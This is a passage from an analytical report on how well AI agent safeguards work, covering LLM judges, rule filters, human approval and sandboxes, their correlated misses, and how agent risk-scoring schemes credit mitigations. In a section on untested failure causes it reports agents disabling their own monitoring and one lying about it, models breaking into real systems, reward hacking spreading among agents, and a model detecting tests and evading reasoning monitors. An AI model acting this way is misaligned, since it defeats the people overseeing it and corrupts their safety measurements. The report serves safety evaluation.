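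One company submitted only an annotated spreadsheet, in which it calculated that its jet-fuel tank needed no further protection. The reviewers found several possible errors and concluded that the tank would need a system rated SIL 1 or higher. By the time they published their report, the company had decided to install a SIL 2 system. The reviewers don't say whether their criticism prompted the decision, but the spreadsheet gave them specific figures to dispute, unlike a statement that the tank was adequately protected.

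## How well do safeguards on AI agents work, alone and together?

Much of the undeserved credit in other industries was based on figures that nobody had measured. For AI agents, researchers and companies have begun to measure how often individual safeguards miss a dangerous action. These measurements are better than guesses, but the same safeguard can earn more than a point on one test and almost nothing on another.

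### What filters and judges miss

Rule filters work best on the kinds of action they were written to stop. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a filter with 174 text patterns on 560 agent actions that it should have stopped. It missed 13.4% of them overall, but 52.9% of 87 that came from areas its default rules don't cover, such as cloud accounts. A cruder blocklist with 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the 560.

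Simple filters can raise many false alarms. *SkillGate* (2026) compares scanners for "skill" files, which give coding agents extra instructions. Two static scanners, which inspect a file without running anything, flagged 17.4% and 50.4% of 1,500 harmless files. At the higher rate, engineers will probably stop reading the alarms.

Anthropic has published several tests of auto mode, the LLM judge in its coding agent Claude Code. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the judge missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few real actions, the true miss rate on them could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action.

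Claude Code's auto mode has a quick first stage and a slower second stage that re-examines only what the first one flagged. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real actions it should have blocked, and it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut these false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, because Claude Code blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The second stage therefore lowered the credit by about 0.4 points. This may still be a good trade, since users would probably not tolerate a judge that blocks one in twelve ordinary actions.

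An independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave a much worse result. It used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, where the user's aim was clear but the target or the possible damage was not. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the agent took 253 actions, and auto mode let through 81% of those it should have stopped. This is partly because auto mode lets the agent edit files in its own project without consulting the judge. Among the 160 actions that reached the judge, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones. Another Claude model, with some human checking, decided which actions were dangerous, so some of the labels are open to dispute.

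Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave a newer figure of 11% for 1,053 clearly dangerous commands.

| Safeguard | Test | Missed | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule filter, 174 patterns | 560 actions of many kinds | 13.4% | 0.9 |
| Rule filter, 174 patterns | 87 actions outside its usual areas | 52.9% | 0.3 |
| Blocklist, 50 patterns | 560 actions of many kinds | 85.7% | 0.1 |
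| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 1.2 |
| Auto mode | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | 1.0 |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | 0.8 |
| Auto mode | Actions after ambiguous requests | 81% | 0.1 |

Anthropic changed auto mode between some of these tests, but the choice of test cases probably explains more of the spread in results. A vendor could honestly claim a full point of credit based on the data-leak cases, but a customer whose engineers write vague requests would get almost none of that protection.

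Prompt-injection detectors, which look for instructions planted in the text an agent reads, are harder to rate. In *Parallax*, Fokou (2026) used one to check the agent's actions instead, and it blocked 14 of 50 legitimate actions, including ordinary emails and file changes. The detector's developers had trained it on planted text, which looks different from an agent's actions.

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test agents against planted instructions in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, which combines a detector with the judge. But only 0.09% of attempts, or about two in 2,160, succeeded when the models ran without these safeguards, so the safeguards had almost nothing to stop. The effect of a safeguard is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was more vulnerable. OpenAI's automatic reviewer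 cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, which is worth 0.5 points. OpenAI had released a newer reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

### People who approve without looking

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they seem to read plans more closely than single commands.

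An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Process plants commonly give an operator's response to an alarm one point. With a miss rate of 86.4%, these testers would earn 0.06.

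The counts also show that the testers would add little to an LLM judge. The judge in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands and missed 116. The testers caught 137 of the 937 and 6 of the 116. They would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their failures had been independent of the judge's, so the commands that got past the judge were also harder for people to catch. The judge and the testers both missed 110 commands, so the combination is worth 0.98 points, compared with 0.96 for the judge alone.

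Anthropic has an interest in these results because it wants customers to use auto mode. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and an engineer responsible for a live database may well be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Some users have turned off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A scoring form that gives a point for human approval would need to include a question about whether the prompts are still on.

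Paying more attention would not be enough for people to catch every defect in an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. When they missed these defects, they were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

### Limits on what the agent can do

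Filters, judges and reviewers work only if they recognise a bad action, but permissions, isolation and backups don't depend on this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) gives examples from Claude Code, which can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. Users can also run its commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to the rest of the file system and the network.

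These limits fail for different reasons, mostly gaps in their configuration. The least-privilege accounts that Kaya and colleagues tested stopped the agent from dropping tables but let it delete their rows. A reviewer can look for such gaps by reading the configuration, but no one can look for a judge's blind spots that way.

Limits also take more effort. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A judge is appealing because it needs little setup. Even so, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends using the judge inside an isolated environment.

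Isolation can help detection as well, because it lets a gate observe what a command does before the result becomes permanent. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a gate called Caper that works in four steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which has no network access.
2. It runs the proposed command there and records which files change, which secrets the command reads and where it tries to connect.
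3. It gives a short report of these effects to an LLM judge, along with the user's request.
4. It keeps the result if the judge approves, and otherwise restores the snapshot.

In one test, a user asked the agent to migrate a database with the command "make migrate". The command migrated the database but also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed it because nothing in the text looked wrong. Caper's judge blocked it because the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

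Wu and colleagues created 102 tasks with this kind of hidden damage. Without any gate, 71.6% of them ended in harm. Across five gates that read only text, including a rule checker and auto mode, the rate ranged from 62.7% to 94.1%. With Caper, it was 7.8%. They also gave each dangerous task a harmless twin with the same request and command. A judge without the report blocked 61.8% of the twins, while Caper blocked 1.0%, so the report reduced both harm and unnecessary blocking.

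The five text-based gates differ in design and come from several developers, but they share a weakness because they all judge a command by its text. If the harmful code is in a script that the command calls, a second text-based gate will probably miss it too. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks with these gates, compared with 19.7% without a gate, so the best of them is worth about 0.1 points. With Caper, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks, which makes it worth about 0.5 points.

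Rollback, like a backup, earns no credit against a leak. YoloFS, an earlier system, shows the agent what a command has changed and leaves the agent to undo it. On the broader set, it did slightly worse than no gate, with 21.2% of tasks harmed, because nobody can recall a credential once the agent has sent it. Caper observes only a single run, and the same program may behave differently the next time.

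### One rule layer and four judges

The stack that Yang tested most closely was a rule filter followed by an LLM judge. The full set had 1,119 agent actions: 560 that should be blocked, 379 that should be allowed and 180 that should get a warning. Each action went to the rule filter and to four LLM judges, three of them Claude models and one recorded as GPT-5.5. Yang withheld the human-written descriptions of the actions from the judges because many gave away the answer.

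The rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Neither reaches the SIL 1 band, which requires a miss rate below 10%. Combining the rule layer with that judge worked much better than combining two judges.

| Pair | Each misses | Both miss if independent | Both missed | Points claimed | Points deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
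| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The rule layer and the judge missed cases almost independently, but the second judge caught only about half of what the first had missed. Across all six pairs of judges, the median correlation between misses was 0.43 if a request for human review counts as a miss. Across the four pairings of the rule layer with a judge, it was 0.01.

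Yang expresses these results as "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate:

n = log(joint miss rate) / log(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. Credits are logarithms too, so n also equals the points the stack should get divided by the average points of its layers. The two judges in the table should get 1.29 points together and average 0.98 individually, so n is 1.3. The rule layer and the judge should get 1.90 together and average 0.93 individually, so n is 2.1.

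Two fully independent layers score 2. If two layers have the same miss rate and always miss the same actions, they score 1.

| Stack | Layers | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 2 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| All four judges | 4 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and any one judge | 2 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 5 | 2.8 |

These figures count requests for human review as misses. The last row depends on only two actions that every layer missed, so it is very uncertain. But four judges clearly worked less well than a single judge behind a rule layer.

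By design, the measure n does not reflect how good the layers are. The 50-pattern blocklist scores at least 1.9 when paired with any of the judges, although it misses 86% of dangerous actions. When two miss rates are that far apart, n is above 1.8 even if the weaker layer catches nothing new. A regulator using n would also need the joint miss rate.

Yang also counted what an extra layer adds to three judges, across the four possible sets of three. With review requests again counted as misses, the rule layer caught 86 actions that the judges had let through, and a fourth judge caught 22. Adding a pack of cloud rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the judges had already stopped everything new that it caught, so the count stayed at 86. A scheme that credited each layer for its own test result would have rewarded this improvement, although the stack was no safer.

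### How far the result carries

Yang did not prove that the rule layer and the judges fail independently. Yang set limits for the independence test in advance, based on outside sources, and the results did not meet them. Because there were so few cases that both missed, the data are compatible with a fair amount of dependence.

The test cases also favour the rule layer because they come from the same project, whose developers had tuned it on one part of the set and patched it after testing on another. On the 87 outside actions, the rule layer missed 52.9%, so adding it to a judge would let through about half of what the judge missed. Yang also tested 558 risky pieces of code from another research team. The rule layer missed 77%, and three judges each missed between 60% and 73%. On this set, the misses of the rule layer and each judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

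Nobody was trying to get past the safeguards in any of these tests. Yang warns that a value near 2 offers no assurance against an attacker who looks for actions that every layer misses.

A judge's measured performance also depends on how its requests for human review are counted. The GPT-5.5 judge requested review on 47 of the 560 actions. It missed 1.4% and was the best judge if these requests count as catches, but missed 9.8% and was an ordinary one if they count as misses. This choice changed five of Yang's conclusions, and in each case counting requests as catches favored the judge that requested review most often.

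The right credit depends on how well the person who gets the request catches dangerous actions. If reviewers caught 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the judge and reviewer together would miss about 8.7%. That would earn 1.1 points, compared with 1.8 for the judge if every request counted as a catch. A reviewer may pay more attention to a rare warning from a judge than to a routine prompt, but a company that wants the higher credit should have to show that its reviewers do.

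The model behind a judge can also change without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. For 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the log field that records which model replied. The substitutions affected 79% of the dangerous actions in the outside set, compared with 32% in the filter's tuning set.

Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 in a later run under somewhat different conditions. On these figures, switching the judge from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 lowers its credit from 1.4 points to 0.8. The results for pairs of safeguards were more stable than the individual miss rates. In the later run, two judges together were again worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer with a judge was again worth about 2.

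### Three meanings of failing together

A correlation of 0.43 between two judges doesn't show why they fail together. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied why safeguards fail together by testing seven of them around a chat model, using automated attacks that tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. They point out that "failing together" can mean three things.

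| Meaning | How they tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Two safeguards are vulnerable on the same requests | The attack adapted to each safeguard separately | No more agreement than between two attacks on an unprotected model |
| Two safeguards miss the same prompt | Every safeguard received the same 800 prompts | Four of the seven changed almost nothing |
| The whole stack fails | The attack adapted to the assembled stack | More failures than the separate tests predicted |

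The comparison in the first row comes from running the attack repeatedly against the model with no safeguards. Successes in different runs correlated at 0.62 because some requests were easier than others. Excluding the strongest safeguard, the correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. None was clearly higher than the correlation without safeguards, so these correlations are not clear evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

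Controlling for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the correlation between these safeguards. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in software, where some inputs are hard for everyone. The reduction was 48% with another kind of attack and 34% on a model that refused harmful requests more readily. Yang's estimate for the LLM judges ranges from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. Difficulty therefore explains much of the correlation, but neither paper establishes exactly how much.

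The cause doesn't matter for the credit, because an action that gets past both judges does the same damage either way, but it does affect what the company should do next. If the judges shared a flaw, replacing one of them could help. If some actions are hard for any judge that reads the text, the company needs a safeguard that works on something other than the text.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the safeguards worked less well together than separate tests predicted. Without the strongest safeguard, the other six together let through 57% of harmful requests. The separate tests had predicted 47%, the share that got past all six when each was tested alone, even though that estimate accounted for overlap between the safeguards. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five lowered the rate by only about 8 percentage points. All seven safeguards together also refused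 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards change the input to the next one, which separate tests can't capture.

The strongest safeguard let through 3% of requests under one attack and 19% under another that made far fewer attempts, so its credit fell from 1.5 points to 0.7. The tests used two small, fairly old open models answering single requests, so the numbers won't carry over to agents. The warning about testing parts separately probably does apply to agents, because their gates also influence one another. For example, an agent blocked at one gate tries something else.

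### Models that make the same mistakes

Buying judges from different developers may not make them more independent. Yang paired a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek with each of the other four judges, and the pairs provided the equivalent of 1.3 to 1.4 independent layers, about the same as two judges from one developer.

Research on language models in general has found similar results. Yang cites a 2025 paper by Kim, Garg and colleagues, which found that when two models from different developers are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more than half the time. Goel, Struber and colleagues found in 2025 that models are worse at overseeing models whose errors they share. Kohli's 2026 paper on panels of LLM judges is titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

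Programs written by coding agents share mistakes too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with agents in place of students. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. In a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance.

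That excess is smaller than the tenfold excess among the students, but one program failed more than 10,000 times, which accounts for most of the coincidences expected by chance. The faulty programs often failed on exactly the same inputs, even when different agents had written them in different languages. Many made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

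Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million to 131, which is worth 0.5 points. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen below one per million, which is worth almost three points. A form that multiplied the failure rates would therefore give about six times as much credit as it should.

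The models' training could be another shared cause of failure. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making models behave as intended with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. The three easiest to apply today share almost all of their failure conditions. These are training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. All three could fail, for example, if a model learned early on to pretend to share its developers' aims.

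Dung and Mai found less overlap between two other techniques: AI debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge, and representation engineering, in which developers adjust a model's internal activity. Between them, these avoid most of the seven conditions. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, so it can't support a numerical estimate. But it gives a reason to doubt that a judge is independent of the agent it checks when both have had the same kind of training.

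### Causes that no fixed test covers

Most of these miss rates come from tests that use a fixed set of actions and keep the safeguards switched on. In late 2026, several reports described failures that such tests would not have caught.

Agents can weaken the safeguards placed on them. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that this might be harmless persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. A monitor catches nothing while it is off, however well it scored in its own test. Process safety already accounts for this by giving a protection layer no credit unless access to it is secure.

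Isolation can fail too, and the same fault may weaken another safeguard. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* discussed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged this behaviour reckless but found no attempt to hide it. The misconfiguration broke the isolation and also made the testers' assurance false, but the models kept trusting it. Isolation and the model's own caution therefore depended on the same setup, although they would look like two separate safeguards on a scoring form.

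Agents can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company with forty agents could therefore see many of them attempt dangerous actions more often at the same time, even if it had tested each one separately and found nothing wrong. Its gates would face more attempts, so a low miss rate per attempt would no longer keep accidents rare.

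Finally, some models can tell when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If the database agent behaves more carefully during a trial than in production, the company will underestimate how often it attempts something destructive, and every residual risk calculated from that figure will be too low. A longer trial would not correct this, because the agent could recognise that trial too.

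## How do existing scoring schemes for AI agents treat mitigations?

In four recent scoring schemes for AI agents and other AI systems, an assessor rates the safeguards or the human oversight around the agent, and the rating affects the score or the agent's freedom to act. None of the schemes' formulas includes measured miss rates.

The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is the most detailed of the four schemes. It comes from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP published it with a mapping to AIUC-1, a separate standard for AI agents, so companies can use the two together.

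### From a software flaw to an agent's score

AIVSS rates one flaw in one agent at a time, on a scale from 0 to 10. The assessor starts with the flaw's base score under CVSS 4.0, the current version of the system for grading software flaws. CVSS 4.0 separates damage to the system an attacker breaks into from damage to other systems. This distinction suits agents because an attacker who takes one over can often use its tools to reach other systems.

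The assessor then rates ten features of the agent that could make the flaw more harmful. Each gets 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Feature | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in production |
| Tools | It has read-only tools or none | It has broad, powerful tools, such as database or cloud control |
| Language | Only structured inputs drive it | Plain-language prompts drive its actions |
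| Context | It takes no account of its surroundings | Many signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely and guardrails are weak |
| Opacity | Logs explain every decision | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers across sessions |
| Identity | It has one fixed account | It takes on different roles as it runs |
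| Multi-agent | It works alone | It belongs to a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Its configuration is fixed | It can change its tools or run code it has written |

These ratings fill part of the gap between the base score and 10:

uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of ratings / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working attack or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the danger is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default at 0.97 because many attacks on agents are plain text that needs no programming, and attackers can use AI to turn a description into a working attack.

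The mitigation factor is 1.00 if mitigations are absent or ineffective, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong. Partial mitigations are incomplete, hard to enforce reliably, or untested against realistic misuse. Strong mitigations must be effective, validated and consistently enforceable in real operation.

In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an internet-facing agent, which uses its internal coding tools to infect the company's systems. The base score is 9.4 and the ten ratings add up to 9, so the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or 0.52. The final score is 9.9, which is Critical. If the assessor rated the mitigations "strong", the score would be multiplied by 0.67 and fall to 6.6, which is Medium.

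### What the word "strong" is worth

All ten of OWASP's worked examples use the default factor of 1.00, so none of them shows a mitigation earning credit. Seven score Critical (9.0 or above) and three score High (7.0 to 8.9). Applying the other two factors to four of them gives these results:

| Example | No credit | Partial | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.9 Critical | 8.2 High | 6.6 Medium |
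| Manipulated memory | 8.9 High | 7.4 High | 5.9 Medium |
| Missing logs | 8.3 High | 6.9 Medium | 5.5 Medium |
| Manipulated goals | 7.1 High | 5.9 Medium | 4.7 Medium |

With strong mitigation, all ten examples would be Medium. Strong mitigation reduces even a score of 10 to 6.7, so an assessor who rates the mitigation as strong rules out a High or Critical score, however severe the flaw is. Partial mitigation rules out Critical, because the highest possible score is then 8.3.

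AIVSS does not define how much risk a point stands for, so nobody can work out how much risk reduction the label "strong" should require. If the score were proportional to risk, a factor of 0.67 would earn 0.17 points of mitigation credit, about as much as a filter that misses two out of three dangerous statements. If each point stood for a factor of ten, as in SORA, mitigations would have to prevent more than 99.9% of the harm to take 3.3 points off the tool-misuse score. Both readings are compatible with the word "strong", but the risk left after mitigation differs more than a thousandfold between them.

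OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal, so the step from 5 to 6 need not mean the same as the step from 9 to 10. It tells users not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. But the formula adds and multiplies such numbers, so the same mitigation label takes 3.3 points off tool misuse and 2.3 off manipulated goals. OWASP's advice to use the severity band instead of the decimals doesn't solve this, because the mitigation factor has its largest effect on the band. OWASP is also developing decision trees to turn the bands into decisions for particular organisations, but these would start from the same bands.

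The best part of AIVSS is that it gives mitigations no credit by default. OWASP's reason is that mitigations for agents are often incomplete, easy to bypass or unvalidated, so the assessor must demonstrate otherwise. SORA treats a parachute in much the same way, but it also specifies how much a mitigation must reduce the risk and who must check the evidence. The AIVSS definitions specify neither. For example, Claude Code's auto mode missed 11% of dangerous actions in one test and 81% in another, so one assessor could call it validated and another weak.

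Disagreement about the mitigation label affects the score far more than disagreement about the agent's features. In the tool-misuse example, changing the label from "none" to "partial" changes the score by 1.7, while moving one of the ten feature ratings by half a point changes it by 0.03.

OWASP justifies the floor of 0.67 by arguing that no mitigation can fully remove the risk that an agent's autonomy and other features add. It describes the value as provisional and agreed among the designers, and plans to calibrate it once organisations report how well their mitigations work. But the formula doesn't match the argument, because it applies the factor to the whole score. The agent's features add only 0.52 points to the tool-misuse score, while strong mitigation removes 3.3, so most of the reduction comes from the part of the score that reflects the ordinary software flaw. If the factor applied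 only to the 0.52 points, the score would be 9.8 and would stay Critical.

OWASP recommends that a committee use the scores, along with its own judgement, to classify each agent system as High, Moderate or Low risk. The classification determines how much testing the agent needs and whether a senior governance board must approve it. A team that wants to avoid the board therefore has an incentive to argue for the "strong" band, and the people who check its argument may all work for the same company.

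### Counting one control twice

Several of the ten ratings already account for safeguards. Human approval lowers the autonomy rating, a restricted set of tools lowers the tools rating, and strict guardrails lower the rating for non-determinism. The scoring steps don't prevent an assessor from then citing the same controls as evidence of strong mitigation.

In OWASP's example of manipulated goals, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant over many conversations until it gives inaccurate answers. The base score is only 2.1, but the agent's ratings add up to 6.5 and raise the total score to 7.1. If the company then had a person approve every action, added strict guardrails, limited the agent's memory to one session and improved its logs, each change would lower one rating by half a point. The ratings would add up to 4.5.

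| Where the assessor counts the four changes | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 7.1 | High |
| In the ten ratings only | 5.5 | Medium |
| In the mitigation factor only, as "strong" | 4.7 | Medium |
| In both | 3.7 | Low |

Counting the changes twice moves the agent into the lowest band, which neither method does alone. The effect would be slight for tool misuse, because a base score of 9.4 leaves the ratings little room to change the result. The problem is therefore worst for mild flaws in powerful agents, which are the cases AIVSS was meant to highlight.

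In such cases OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw. The formula supports this advice, but it gives too little credit for repairs. If engineers repaired the flaw completely, lowering its base score from 2.1 to 0, the formula would still give 6.3, because the agent's features add more to the score when the base score is lower. In practice an assessor would presumably close the case despite that score.

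### Three other places to put a mitigation

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) scores 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities from 0 to 1. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores an agent's individual actions from 0 to 100. *Recursive Governance*, the proposal for finance, sorts whole agents into three tiers, with Tier 1 the riskiest. Each scheme accounts for mitigations at a different stage of the calculation, which largely determines how much mitigations can change the result.

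| Scheme | Where mitigations enter | Example of their effect |
|---|---|---|
| AIVSS | A multiplier at the end, and some of the ten ratings | 9.9 to 6.6, Critical to Medium |
| CORTEX | One of six terms in a weighted sum | 0.771 to 0.726, High in both cases |
| AURA | After the score, which decides what safeguards to apply | No set reduction |
| *Recursive Governance* | The autonomy rating | 35.2 to 11.2, Tier 1 to Tier 3 |

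CORTEX gives a 35% weight to a severity term based on likelihood and impact. The remaining terms cover social context, governance, technical exposure, the deployment environment and residual risk. Safeguards such as logs and fallback systems affect the score through the residual-risk term, which has a 15% weight and normally ranges from 0.4 to 0.7. The best safeguards in that range lower the score by 0.045 compared with the worst. For prompt injection, the score stays in the High band across this range. Even a residual-risk term of zero would only reduce the score to 0.67, which is Moderate.

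Such a scheme gives a company little reason to exaggerate its safeguards or to improve them. The governance term may even penalise good practice, because it raises the risk score more for organisations with auditable AI management than for those that only document their processes, apparently because strict oversight usually goes with high stakes. Muhammad and colleagues also describe the residual-risk term inconsistently. They report that lowering it from 0.60 to 0.55 raised scores by 0.02 to 0.03, but under their formula this change lowers the score by 0.0075.

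AURA reverses the usual order by scoring an action first and using the score to choose mitigations, so a safeguard cannot lower the score that determines whether the agent needs it. Under sample thresholds, an action that scores below 30 goes ahead, one between 30 and 60 gets safeguards suited to its risks, and one above 60 goes to a person. In the main example, an agent is about to submit someone's personal details to an unfamiliar website. The action scores 58, so the agent first confirms which email address to use and verifies the user's identity.

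Credit can still return through the agent's memory. If a user keeps approving sign-ups when notified, AURA can stop asking about low-risk ones. Satta Chiris and Mishra present this as learning the user's preferences, but the user may simply have stopped reading the notifications. AURA would have inferred from the approvals of Anthropic's paid testers that dangerous commands needed less supervision.

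The AURA score is also a weighted average, which can hide one severe problem. Suppose a database agent's action gets the maximum for irreversible damage and zero on four other dimensions of equal weight. It scores 20, so the sample thresholds, which use only the average, would let it through automatically. Satta Chiris and Mishra offer an optional measure of how concentrated the risk is. It would be 80 out of 100 for this action, and they recommend a targeted review in such cases.

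### Two tiers for a signature

*Recursive Governance* gives human oversight the most credit of the four schemes. Its formula is

score = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tools

Impact runs from 1 to 10, autonomy from 1 to 5, and the tools term from 0 to 20. A score of 28.5 or more puts an agent in Tier 1, and a score below 15.2 puts it in Tier 3. One agent in the paper, which executes trades, has an impact of 10 and a tools term of 13, and its tier depends on how people supervise it.

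| Human oversight | Autonomy | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews individual actions | 5 | 35.2 | 1 |
| People see only the exceptions | 4 | 29.2 | 1 |
| Someone reviews summary logs once a day | 3 | 23.2 | 2 |
| Someone can step in before a timeout | 2 | 17.2 | 2 |
| Someone approves every action | 1 | 11.2 | 3 |

A daily log review is enough to move the agent from Tier 1 to Tier 2, although it cannot stop trades the agent has already made. If someone approves every action, every agent falls in Tier 3, whatever its impact and tools, because the highest possible score is then 14. The score doesn't depend on how many bad trades the approver would catch. If the approver caught them at the rate of Anthropic's testers, approval would justify 0.06 points of mitigation credit, but under this scheme it moves the agent two tiers.

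Oversight can count twice in this scheme as well. The description of the highest impact rating includes a lack of human confirmation, so an assessor might lower both ratings when a person can step in. Lowering the trading agent's impact from 10 to 8 for this reason would cut its score from 17.2 to 14.8 and move it from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

The tier then determines how thoroughly the company tests the agent. A Tier 1 agent must undergo prompt injection attempts, tests of extreme values in every tool call, and an analysis of at least 500 samples of its reasoning, while a Tier 3 agent needs only checks on its outputs. As with the drone's parachute, an undeserved credit does harm in two ways. The approver fails to stop the bad trade, and the company has skipped the tests that might have made that trade less likely.

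The formula caps the tools term so that a long list of harmless tools cannot push an agent into a high tier. An indexing agent with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2, whereas adding up its tools would give 32 and rank it beside the trading agent. The cap protects companies from needless reviews, but a team that wants quick approval will try to lower its score and can do so easily through the autonomy rating.

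### Safeguards that share a weakness

None of the four formulas includes the chance that several safeguards miss the same dangerous action. They also don't use the arithmetic of SORA, safety integrity levels or LOPA, which ties a mitigation's credit to a tenfold reduction in risk or to a probability of failure on demand.

AIVSS gives all the mitigations together a single label, so a company with four LLM judges cannot claim four credits. This avoids the worst result of ignoring dependence. But an assessor might well call the stack strong because it has four layers, and the definition doesn't include a check for whether all four run on the same model. OWASP sensibly tells companies to reassess an agent when its tools, models or connections change, and to consider how combinations of components create new risks, but this advice doesn't change the scoring formula.

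CORTEX runs thousands of simulations with slightly different inputs. For prompt injection, half the simulated scores are below 0.755 and nine in ten are below 0.771. This spread reflects how much Muhammad and colleagues allowed the inputs to vary. The simulation varies a single residual-risk number for all the safeguards together, so it cannot show whether a backup and a filter would fail at the same time. AURA might consider the question "what if multiple failures occur concurrently" when it chooses mitigations, but its score does not account for it.

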